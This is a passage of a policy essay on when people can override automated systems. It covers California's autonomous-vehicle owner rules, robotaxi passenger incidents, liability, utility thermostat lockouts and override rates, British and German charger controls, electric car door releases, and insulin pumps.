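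Federal regulators control how manufacturers build the cars, and they wrote many safety standards on the assumption that a car has a steering wheel and pedals. In 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash-protection standards so that manufacturers could apply them to cars without manual controls, but other standards remained obstacles. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption, which has traditionally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In August 2025 the agency gave Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, an exemption to demonstrate a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. These vehicles were built for fleets. If a household bought one, no one could drive it, and the household would depend completely on whoever kept its software running.

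### What a private owner may change in California

California has the most detailed American rules for people who might own such a car. The state's DMV announced them on 28 April 2026 and called them the most comprehensive in the nation. The rules define "end user" as the registered owner or lessee of an automated vehicle who is not its manufacturer. The department added the term after companies and others asked for a clear line between the manufacturer's duties and the owner's, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

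Before anyone first uses the self-driving feature, the end user must accept an agreement confirming that they understand what it can and cannot do. A spouse or friend who borrows the car is not an end user and does not have to accept the agreement. At Level 3 this could matter a great deal, because the borrower may have to take over driving.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the owner few choices about how the car behaves:

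| What the owner might want | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| To use self-driving on other roads or in worse weather | No. The manufacturer must design the car so that it cannot drive itself outside the approved conditions |
| To skip a software update | Yes, but the manufacturer must keep self-driving off on public roads until the car has it |
| To carry on while the manufacturer's permit is suspended | No, not with the affected feature |
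| To refuse to share personal data that safe driving does not need | Yes, and the manufacturer may not withhold the car's use for that reason |
| To rely only on the manufacturer's insurance | No. The owner still needs proof of their own |

The rule on updates covers those that improve safety, reflect changes in traffic law or keep maps current. Its purpose is sound, since a car using last year's map may drive the wrong way down a street that has become one-way, endangering other people. An owner who declines an update can still drive the car manually if it has a steering wheel, but otherwise has to leave it at home.

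Owners can also lose the feature through no fault of their own. The DMV may suspend a manufacturer's permit if, for example, the manufacturer gives it misleading information or lets its insurance lapse. The manufacturer must then tell owners about the suspension and the reason for it, but the rules do not entitle owners to compensation. Switching off every copy is the right response when the system is unsafe. If the offence is a paperwork failure, the department could reasonably choose one of its milder penalties, such as a limit on the hours of operation, rather than leave thousands of owners with a car that has lost its main function.

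Until 1 July 2026, police in California had no obvious person to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), says the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw real danger. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as letting police "cite" companies, but Wheelfront, a motoring site, pointed out that the notice carries no fine. The notice has force because the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, which would cost a robotaxi business far more than a speeding ticket.

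The procedure suits a fleet better than a privately owned car. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice, a formal complaint against the manufacturer, with the car's registration and insurance papers. In a privately owned car, it would be left with the owner's papers, and the rules do not require the owner to forward it.

The owner's position is also less clear than in Britain. The California Vehicle Code, parts of which appear in GovBuddy's *SB 1315* (2026), defines the operator of an automated car as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Someone who starts their own car from the back seat is therefore its operator, while a robotaxi customer who only enters a destination is a passenger. The rule on notices does not expressly protect an operator from also getting an ordinary ticket.

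The code also requires that the operator be able to take control in several ways, such as with the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel. The 2026 rules allow cars with none of these if they meet federal standards or have an exemption, yet the manufacturer must still certify that the car meets every item on the code's list. The list is open-ended, so perhaps a stop button would count. The legislature wrote the requirement before such cars were close to sale, and it would do better to specify what control, if any, it now wants the operator to have.

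Owners may not disable the equipment that checks whether they are paying attention. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1313* (2024) bans buying, selling, possessing or using a device specifically designed to defeat driver monitoring, and makes a breach an infraction, the mildest kind of offence. It covers Level 2 cars as well as automated ones. Repairers and owners may still work on the car in line with the manufacturer's safety standards, and the bill exempts changes made under federal disability law, which a driver who cannot hold a wheel in the usual way may need.

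The ban also does not stop anyone from "taking immediate steps to protect the life or physical safety" of people in the vehicle. Few laws about a device's limits make an explicit exception for emergencies, and this one is a good model. The exception does not mention people outside the car, so a driver who acted to save a pedestrian would have to rely on the general defence of necessity.

California's ban on fitting devices made to defeat the driver monitor is justified, because people supervise these systems poorly even with monitoring. But it narrows the freedom that federal copyright law gives vehicle owners. An owner who may lawfully bypass a software lock to modify a car can still commit an offence in California by fitting such a device.

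California also considered protecting the owner's choice to drive. The original version of Senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill, SB 1315, would have barred manufacturers from using updates to remove manual driving or to require automation where drivers had previously been able to drive themselves. Cabaldon argued, in a statement quoted by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, that no "silent software update" should stop Californians from driving their own cars. The committee's staff objected that some updates fix security faults, and that letting owners reject them could endanger everyone on the road. The rewritten bill dropped the restrictions on updates and instead required manufacturers to let drivers switch off the automation wherever they had previously been able to drive manually, with a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

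This was a sensible compromise, because it protected the override and let manufacturers send any security fixes they liked. It would have done nothing for the buyer of a car that never had manual controls. No organization had registered support or opposition when the committee considered the bill, and a later committee approved it by 15 votes to none. On 30 August 2026, an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file, and it had gone no further when the legislature finished its session. Newton (2026) reported the end of the session in *Streetsblog Legislative Update* on 2 September. No manufacturer seems to have removed manual driving from cars already sold, so the bill addressed a fear more than an existing practice, though Xiaomi's horsepower update shows that the fear has some basis.

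### Passengers who could not make the car stop or go

Robotaxi passengers already ride in cars they cannot drive. In December 2024, Mike Johns was taking a Waymo to the airport in Scottsdale, Arizona, when it began circling a car park. He filmed himself on the phone to the company's support line as the car kept circling. The representative could not stop the circling immediately and asked him to use the app. Johns barely caught his flight. Waymo did not charge him for the ride and said a software update had already fixed the problem.

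In May 2021, a Waymo carrying Joel Johnson in Chandler, Arizona, stopped in the road because it couldn't handle some traffic cones. It drove off when the company's roadside crew came to help, then got stuck again. Waymo said that its remote staff had given the car wrong guidance, and that it had used the episode to improve its procedures. A human driver would have understood the cones in a moment, but Waymo doesn't allow its customers to use the car's steering wheel.

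Neither man was hurt, and two incidents cannot show how often this happens, but they do show how little control a passenger has. Johns needed the car to accept a request to stop, and the fastest remedy was controlled by people who had not designed that remedy for a frightened customer on the telephone. A pull-over button works only if the passenger can find it and the car responds. In this case, the car would have had to respond while its software could not get it out of a car park.

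Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation. So many asked at the same time that the answers came late. Waymo then changed its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The change was probably right for that failure, but it means the software will make more decisions without a person in the next one.

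California now requires driverless cars that carry passengers to have a two-way link to remote staff, and requires manufacturers to report every three months on cars that became immobilized. The DMV stopped collecting reports of every time someone switched off the automation, because it had learned little about safety from them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a post from San Francisco's transport authority, the SFCTA. Its sponsor, Senator Cortese, said in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that the law would require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American licence. Most of the rest of the law concerns police and fire crews, who will have more power over a stalled robotaxi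 than its passengers will.

### Should liability follow control?

It seems unfair to hold owners responsible for what a car does if they cannot override it. This principle is most convincing for punishment. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had turned off the car's original emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. Investigators concluded that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and they also criticized Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

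Vasquez was working and had a duty to watch the road, so some blame was fair. But the company had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and that person alone faced criminal charges. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. British law now protects the user-in-charge from this, and American states that expect private owners to use Level 3 cars would do well to copy it.

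Compensation is different, because an injured pedestrian needs money quickly and cannot investigate software. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for the harm it does even when nobody was at fault, and compulsory insurance pays. Under a 2018 British act, the insurer of an automated car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. Both arrangements make the owner's policy pay for driving the owner did not control, which is reasonable because insurance spreads the cost without requiring anyone to blame the owner. California's requirement that the owner carry insurance, in addition to the manufacturer's $5 million of cover, can be defended in the same way.

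The manufacturer should usually pay the final bill, since only it can correct the software in every car. Owners should answer for the decisions they still make, such as whether to clean a blocked sensor or tamper with the system. The British act lets an insurer refuse or limit cover for an owner who made forbidden changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Disputes over missed updates are less likely under California's stricter rule, because the car should not be driving itself without the update.

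When a driver and a car share control, the driver and the manufacturer can share liability. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot had gone through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and was accidentally pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The jurors evidently did not think the driver's override ended Tesla's responsibility for how it had designed and sold the system.

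If liability simply passed with control, manufacturers would have a bad incentive. A system that detected an unavoidable crash could hand the car back one second before impact and make the human legally responsible. NHTSA's crash-reporting order guards against this in its statistics by counting crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Courts could similarly hold the manufacturer liable until the person has had a realistic chance to take over. On Merat's figures, 30 seconds would be about right for the person to regain steady steering, and ten would be too short.

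Manufacturers could respond to greater liability by restricting owners further, since any override could let an amateur cause a crash that the company may have to pay for. Making people responsible for overrides they choose would reduce that pressure. An owner who takes the wheel without being asked and hits someone the car would have avoided should normally bear the cost. The manufacturer should have to prove that the car would have avoided the person, because it has the sensor records and the expertise.

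## Who controls heating, cooling and charging at home?

Home air conditioners and car chargers draw on the same electricity network as the neighbours' appliances, often at the same hour. Supply and demand on that network must always match. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislators, that a shortfall can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. Utilities therefore maintain power plants that sit idle most of the year and run only when demand peaks. They can also use demand response, which means asking, paying or ordering customers to use less electricity during those peaks.

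A household that runs its air conditioner during a power shortage imposes a cost on other people, which economists call an externality, because the price it pays barely changes. *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) reports that California's wholesale price came close to $2,000 per megawatt-hour in early September 2022. This equals $2 per kilowatt-hour, several times what most households paid. The gap is a good reason to let a utility adjust thermostats, but it does not settle whether the household should be allowed to change them back.

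### How the command arrives

Utilities often cannot send commands directly to a customer's thermostat. *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, describes tests in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. Their company, Olivine, sent each request to the thermostat manufacturer's servers, which converted it into commands and sent these to the devices over the internet. A thermostat can therefore drop out of a utility's programme if its manufacturer stops supporting it. Manufacturers charge an annual subscription and a fee per device for this access to their servers.

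One of the two brands in the tests also let the sender block the household from overriding the command. Olivine never used this feature, but it allows the same thermostat to have a soft limit one day and a hard limit the next, with no visible change to the device.

The utility can send a command to raise the thermostat's target temperature, say from 71°F to 73°F, or to switch the compressor off for 15 minutes and on for the next 15. Some programmes cool the house beforehand so that it takes longer to warm up.

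Xcel Energy, which supplies electricity to much of Colorado, pays customers $100 to join its AC Rewards programme and $25 a year to stay in it. In the summer of 2020, it adjusted their thermostats 15 times, by 4°F for four or six hours. At 15 events a year, the $25 payment comes to about $1.70 per event.

South Dakota's regulators asked why customers should get a rebate if they could opt out. Xcel Energy replied that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove those customers from the programme. Use of the override is therefore tracked and can be limited in practice, although the contract sets no maximum number of uses.

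### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, with outdoor temperatures in the 90s°F, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Xcel had locked 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. The company blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

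The programme had 22,190 participants in Colorado, out of 1.5 million Xcel customers, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*. Xcel had run it for six years without locking a thermostat, though its website warned that a system emergency could, on rare occasions, trigger an adjustment that customers could not override.

Xcel Energy's *Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* defined this power more precisely, though Colorado's terms may have differed. Customers could leave "Voluntary Events" at any time but not "Mandatory Events". Xcel could call a mandatory event only after a formal alert that the supplier could no longer meet its customers' expected demand, and it had to notify customers by e-mail. If Xcel had supplied and installed a customer's thermostat free of charge, the company owned it for the first two years.

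An Xcel vice president, Emmett Romine, told Denver7 that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Both statements can be true, because a customer who had freely overridden the utility for six summers had little reason to remember a clause that Xcel had never used.

Xcel also had evidence that customers were poorly informed. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation that the consultancy Guidehouse finished a year before the lockout. Most participants learned of an event only while it was happening, from the thermostat or because the house felt warmer. Guidehouse recommended clearer explanations and suggested notifying participants by e-mail or text message. Xcel could have sent a short reminder every June, at very little cost, that it could lock thermostats in an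 emergency.

Xcel Energy kept recruiting customers for AC Rewards after the lockout. Its *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported more than 6,300 new participants in nine months, and the paragraph on the program did not mention the lockout. Most of those months came before the lockout, so we can't tell much from the figure about whether it put people off. In August 2025, during another hot spell with a plant outage, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked all its customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m.

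In August 2026, an enrolment page for Xcel Energy told customers that they would "stay in complete control" and could "opt out of any event, any time". Google, whose Nest thermostats work with the programme, had warned Xcel customers that the utility might call a "critical" event if the grid urgently needed one. If Xcel can still lock thermostats, which angered people in 2022, the enrolment page is misleading. By contrast, Seattle City Light promises in its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* never to override a customer's decision to opt out.

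### How many people override

Smart thermostats record every change, so the evidence on overrides is much better for them than for cars. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. Users overrode the events 12.9 percent of the time, and the utilities lost a similar share of the power reduction they had expected. The override rate depended especially on the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, the household's previous experience of demand response and how often people normally changed the setting.

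Longer events usually lead to more overrides. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites a Massachusetts pilot in which 10 percent of participants opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30 percent out of an eight-hour one. It also modelled the behaviour of 27,764 thermostats. People who changed the setting by 2°F did so after about half an hour on average, while those who changed it by 8°F did so after about 15 minutes. The least comfortable people therefore override first, so a utility that asks for too large a cut in energy use may get it only briefly.

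Frequent messages can also annoy people. In one test period, Olivine sent a new temperature setting every hour, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed the whole series of commands on any test day.

Some of the discomfort customers report may come from expecting it. Guidehouse surveyed Xcel customers after days with an event and, for comparison, after a day without one. Nearly half of those asked about the uneventful day still reported a change in comfort. After real events, 20 percent of respondents said they had opted out, including 44 percent of those who had known an event was taking place. Customers are entitled to know why their house is getting warmer, but notifying them is awkward for utilities because those who know about an event are more likely to opt out.

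Other estimates vary widely. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* used data from the same thermostat brand's data-sharing programme as many of these studies and found that users overrode 35 percent of events. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), a report on a pilot run by electric cooperatives, puts the rate at 13 percent for summer events and 6 percent for winter ones. Utilities remove customers who opt out often, as Bourg and colleagues point out, so the rates in established programmes probably understate how often an ordinary household would override events.

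The largest disagreement is about how much overrides reduce the benefit to the grid. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, 2022) modelled 403 thermostats in a Southern California programme. About 15 percent of participants left each event, much as in the larger study, but this halved the savings in cooling. In the last hour, overrides pushed electricity use above what it would have been without the programme.

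That is possible because an air conditioner has to work hard to cool a house that has already warmed up. Bourg and colleagues also found that people who opted out tended to set the thermostat about a degree beyond where it had been before the event. The study by Sarran and colleagues is much larger and is the better guide to an average event. The Californian result is still a reason for caution about long events, because a utility usually needs the reduction most in the final hours, when solar power is fading.

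### What an override costs the utility

Suppose N homes would each cut their demand by r kilowatts if nobody intervened, and a share s of them override at the start. The reduction that remains is

N × r × (1 − s)

To get back to the original amount, the utility needs N ÷ (1 − s) homes. The increase is slightly larger than s because some of the new households will override too. With 10,000 homes and 1 kilowatt each, the planned reduction is 10 megawatts:

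| Share of the reduction lost | Where the figure comes from | Reduction left | Extra homes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Winter events in the cooperatives' pilot | 9.4 MW | 640 |
| 12.9% | Sarran and colleagues | 8.7 MW | 1,480 |
| 30% | Eight-hour event in Massachusetts | 7.0 MW | 4,290 |
| 50% | Craig and colleagues | 5.0 MW | 10,000 |

At the 12.9 percent rate that Sarran and colleagues found, overrides cause only a modest loss of power. The utility can make it up by recruiting 15 percent more homes, while leaving everyone in control. A lock would recover the same power without new recruits, but if it drove away more than 12.9 percent of participants, the programme would deliver less than it had with the override.

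By the same arithmetic, Xcel's lock preserved roughly 4.4 megawatts of savings if a fifth of the 22,190 customers would otherwise have overridden, at 1 kilowatt each. If overrides halve the savings, as Craig and colleagues estimated, it preserved about 11 megawatts. A large power plant produces hundreds of megawatts, so the lock made a small contribution to replacing one.

A small contribution can still matter if the alternative is a blackout. A utility that is 4.4 megawatts short would have to cut off about 1,500 homes drawing 3 kilowatts each, fridges and lifts included. Keeping about 4,400 households warmer than they wanted for an afternoon is a much milder imposition. If blackouts really were close, Xcel's lock was easier to justify than its critics acknowledged. An outside body should have to confirm that risk, as the Minnesota terms required.

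### Persuading people to leave the setting alone

California's 2022 heatwave suggests a way to reduce overrides without a lock. The state's grid operator issued public appeals to save power, called Flex Alerts, on ten consecutive days, and on some of them utilities also adjusted the thermostats of customers in automated programmes. On the seventh day, 6 September, the state sent an emergency message to 27 million mobile phones at 5:48 p.m., warning that the power might be cut unless people used less.

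Anderson and colleagues compared 3,274 Californian households in automated programmes and 5,180 Californian households outside them with 3,706 households in neighbouring states. Before the phone alert, households outside the programmes raised their thermostats by an average of 0.04°F during the appeals, and by the third day they had largely grown used to them. Households in the programmes raised theirs by about 0.4°F when the utility called an event, but many overrode it. After the phone alert, overrides fell sharply and the average increase reached 1.1°F, which cut the running time of their air conditioners by at most about seven minutes an hour.

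Part of their explanation is that a household keeps whatever setting is already in place unless the gain from changing it is worth the trouble. Automation makes the energy-saving setting the default, and a warning of blackouts makes people less inclined to undo it. But if the adjustment is too large, people have a reason to get up and change it.

The households had chosen to join these programmes. The state sent only one such message, so nobody knows how well a fifth or tenth would work. People got used to the weaker appeals within days, so a state would be wise to use the phone alert sparingly.

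Appeals may also work in cold weather. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) examines a request to turn down the heating in Michigan after a fire at a natural gas plant. During the emergency, 3,036 Michigan households kept their thermostats at 67.1°F on average, compared with 68.7°F in 9,221 households elsewhere. Some of that gap may have existed before the request.

Anderson and colleagues estimate that the Californian measures cut peak demand by 800 to 1,300 megawatts in total. Automated programmes achieved far more per household than the other measures, but they supplied less than a tenth of the total because few people had joined. California therefore had much more to gain from recruiting households than from preventing participants from overriding the automation.

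### Britain protects the override

The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, as originally made, require private charge points in Great Britain to be able to respond to signals from the grid and to let their owners override that response. The override requirement also covers charge points sold with a demand-response contract, so a company that locked owners out as Xcel did would be supplying equipment that broke the regulations.

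The charge point must come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. On first use, the owner can accept these hours, change them or remove them. Someone who comes home at 6 p.m. and needs to leave at 8 can start charging at once, at the electricity supplier's price at that time. The default hours rely on the same inertia that Anderson and colleagues describe, since many owners will presumably never change them.

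Charge points must also wait for a random period of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change the rate. Without this delay, 100,000 cars charging at 7 kilowatts could add 700 megawatts of demand the moment a cheap night rate began. Spread over ten minutes, the increase is about 70 megawatts a minute. Owners can cancel this delay too, but few have a reason to mind waiting ten minutes at night.

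The regulations' one hard limit is that a charge point must refuse an override that may put someone's health or safety at risk. A charge point must also still be able to charge a car after losing its network connection, and must keep its smart functions if the owner changes electricity supplier, which protects owners from some of the problems of tethered devices.

One weakness is that the duty to allow an override of demand response covers only the owner of the charge point, whereas the regulations on safety and on the random delay also mention other users. A tenant whose landlord owns the charger may have to rely on the landlord's choices.

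### Germany guarantees a minimum

Germany lets the local network operator limit large electrical devices, and the household cannot override it. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, set the detailed rules under section 14a of the Energy Industry Act. Since January 2024, operators have been required to protect the network when it is in danger by reducing the power of newly installed heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioning and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts, according to *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen nach §14a EnWG* (2024), a guide from the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg.

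The network operator sends the command to the company responsible for the meter, which passes it on to the household's equipment. According to the grid-software company envelio, the owner must then make sure that the device carries out the command without delay. A directly controlled device can generally still draw at least 4.2 kilowatts, and Ohra Energie, a regional supplier, tells customers that the law rules out switching it off completely.

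Charging at 4.2 kilowatts adds roughly 23 kilometres of range an hour to a typical electric car, compared with about 60 at the 11 kilowatts of a common home charger. Hardly anyone would notice the difference overnight, but it would matter a lot to a driver who has to make a long trip at short notice and has no way to override the limit.

In return, the household gets lower network charges and a prompt connection. gesetze.legal's *§ 14a EnWG* ties the control to the lower charges. Households can take these as a flat annual reduction or a lower price per kilowatt-hour. The German Energy Agency, dena, argues that connecting heat pumps and chargers cannot wait until operators have strengthened the local network. The consumer federation vzbv (2023) welcomed a right to immediate connection while the rules were still in draft. For many people, occasional slower charging is better than waiting a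 year for an unrestricted charger.

In a published answer to the Bundestag about that draft, the government described a reduction as a last resort. It would require a concrete and acute danger to the local network, which the operator would have to prove to the regulator on request. This is a better safeguard than a contract clause, because a customer who notices the charger slowing down cannot check whether the local cable was overloaded.

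The scheme covers only a fixed list of devices. Owners of night-storage heaters do not have to take part, and Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025) notes that owners of unlisted devices cannot volunteer in return for the discount. This keeps the scheme simple, but it excludes households that would gladly accept some control for a lower bill.

### When a soft limit is enough

The British and German rules differ partly because they deal with different problems. Reducing demand in homes anywhere in the country can solve a national power shortage, but only the few homes connected to an overloaded cable can relieve it.

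When many households are enrolled, a utility can predict what share will override and plan for it. If 10,000 households each have a 12.9 percent chance of overriding, independently of one another, the share that does so will nearly always fall between 12 and 14 percent. Hot weather makes many people override at once, so the real range is wider, but the utility can estimate roughly how much wider from past events. A soft limit is enough for this purpose as long as the utility has enrolled some spare homes and has other reserves in case its estimate is wrong.

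Suppose ten chargers share a cable that can carry 60 kilowatts. At full power they would draw 110 kilowatts, and under the German limit they draw 42. Each override adds 6.8 kilowatts, so the cable can carry two overrides but not three. If each driver has the same 12.9 percent chance of overriding, three or more will do so in about one event in eight. That is too often, because an overload may cut power to the whole street, and households in another town can't relieve the cable by using less.

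The German network operators therefore have a good case for a hard limit on the total, but a weaker one for denying households any override. A metered override could give each driver a few hours of full power a year. If this cut each driver's chance of overriding during an event to 2 percent, three or more of the ten would do so in fewer than one event in a thousand. On those evenings, the system could let the first two drivers charge at full speed and refuse the third request.

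## What must people be able to override when a life is at stake?

A driver whose charger slows down for an evening usually loses only a little time. Overriding an electric car door, an insulin pump or an implanted defibrillator can save or end a life. Almost anyone can safely open the door of a parked car, but extra insulin can kill a patient. Switching off a defibrillator may let a patient die, and sometimes the patient wants that.

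### Car doors that need electricity

In an older car, pulling the handle moves a rod or cable that releases the latch. In many newer electric cars, a button or handle signals a small motor to release it. The motor runs on a low-voltage battery, separate from the large one that drives the wheels. If a crash cuts the supply or the small battery runs down, the button or handle stops working. The people inside then need another way to open the door, even though this isn't strictly a refusal, since no built-in rule blocks the command.

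The 2022 Tesla Model 3 has a mechanical door release only in the front, an unlabelled lever ahead of the window switches (NHTSA, 2026). In some other Teslas, passengers in the back have to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable to use the mechanical release (Michigan Public, 2026). The Model 3 manual explains the front lever but says to use it only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary, so a careful owner may never have touched it before an emergency.

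Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, did not know where the emergency door lever was when his Model 3 caught fire after a crash in 2023. He climbed into the back and broke a window with his legs (Hull, 2025, *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles*). Samuel Tremblett, 20, called the emergency services from a burning Model Y in October 2025 and said he could not get out. Bloomberg Government's *Trapped Tesla Driver's 911 Call* (2026) covers the lawsuit over his death.

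Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths in a dozen such incidents over ten years. According to Carscoops, Bloomberg's reporters reviewed every known fatal US electric-car crash involving a fire and looked for evidence that occupants or rescuers could not open the doors. No federal database records such cases, so the list may well be incomplete. Some of the 15 people might have died even if the doors had opened. More than half of the deaths came in the latest year, but more Teslas were also on the road by then.

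People outside the car can be just as helpless. In September 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into the 2021 Model Y after nine owners reported that they could not open a door. Most were parents who had just put a child in the back seat or were about to take one out. Four broke a window to get in. None reported seeing a warning that the small battery was low. Tesla's manual explains how to power the locks from outside with a separate 12-volt source, but few parents carry one. The agency focused on the outside handles because people can open the doors manually only from the inside. More complaints arrived within days, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Owner Complaints Rise in Probe Over Inoperative Doors After Battery Failures* (2025).

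### Why a door release needs no test of the user

A drunk passenger, a frightened teenager and a stranger who has stopped to help can all use a door release without a licence or an account, and nobody has to decide whether their reason is good enough. Opening the door of a stationary car puts almost nobody else at risk.

A moving car is an exception, and so is a small child who might pull the handle on a motorway. Child locks have long dealt with the risk to children by disabling the inside handle of a back door while leaving the outside one working. This fails if the outside handle needs electricity and the car has lost power.

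Doors also have to stay shut during the crash itself, or people may be thrown out. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V862* (2026) covers 120,423 Teslas recalled because their doors could unlock during a crash. That risk is a reason to use a strong latch and time the unlocking carefully, but not to make the release depend on electricity, because a mechanical handle can hold through an impact and open a second later.

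### China's rule and the American delay

China approved a mandatory standard for car door handles in January 2026. Every side door must have a mechanical release on the outside that works without tools after an accident, and an outside handle must withstand a pull of at least 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. Each door also needs a mechanical handle on the inside, in plain view and with permanent markings, according to Monika (2026), in *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*. Li (2026), in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*, lists power cuts, severe collisions and battery fires among the situations the standard is meant for. The standard applies to newly approved models from 1 January 2027, except for its rules on hand space, which take effect a year later. Models already on sale have until 1 January 2029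 to comply.

China used recalls to deal with cars already on the road. In August 2026 nine manufacturers recalled about 4.27 million cars, nearly 3 million of them Teslas. The regulator objected that Tesla's inside release was too similar in colour to the surrounding trim, according to Electrek's *Tesla recalls nearly 3 million cars in China over door escape risk* (2026). Tesla's remedy is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows after a crash. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American advocacy group, told Claims Journal (*Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety*, 2026) that this would be much less effective than changing the hardware. He wanted one handle to work both the electronic and the mechanical release.

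Brooks is right about the handle, because people in a panic repeat the movement they make every day. The label is still worth having, since it costs almost nothing and an open window gives rescuers a way in. But lowering the window needs power, which may fail in the same crash. A label inside the car also doesn't help passers-by open the doors from outside. Chinese state media reported that passers-by could not open the doors of a Xiaomi SU7 after a crash and fire in which the driver died, according to The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles* (2026).

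The United States has moved more slowly. In July 2026 NHTSA refused Clouse's request for a defect investigation into the 2022 Model 3. It had found only one complaint about the hidden lever among some 179,000 cars, which was Clouse's own. But few people have a crash that cuts the power, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many drivers could find the lever if they needed it. The agency also noted that no federal standard specifies where a release must be or how manufacturers must label it.

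NHTSA agreed to start work on a rule for all new vehicles, but a spokesperson stressed that this was not a decision to issue one, according to Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (2026). Brooks did not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030, Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026) reported. In May, a House committee approved a faster route, a bill that would require mechanical releases that are readily accessible and usable without power, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* (2026). Consumer Reports says the requirement covers interior releases, so it would help Clouse but not a parent locked out of the car with a child inside.

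Fifteen deaths in ten years is few compared with the tens of thousands of Americans who die on the roads every year, but the remedy is cheap. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs new rules. Better releases that added $5 to the cost of each of a million cars a year would be worth the money if they prevented one death every two and a half years.

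### How an insulin pump doses

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and need a steady supply to stay alive. Too little insulin for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can leave a person confused, then unconscious, and is occasionally fatal.

An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Every few minutes, its controller predicts the patient's glucose level and increases, reduces or stops the insulin. Most systems are hybrids, in which the patient still has to enter meals because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. In the trial *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, for example, an algorithm controlled insulin delivery while a standard calculator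 worked out the dose for each meal.

Patients with automated insulin pumps can usually adjust their meal settings and, within a range the manufacturer allows, their glucose target. They can order an extra dose up to a maximum, pause the insulin, or switch to manual mode, in which the pump delivers insulin at rates set in advance. One American system, the iLet, gives them fewer choices. They enter their weight and describe each meal as usual size, larger or smaller, but they cannot order a correction dose. They can still take off the pump and inject insulin with a pen.

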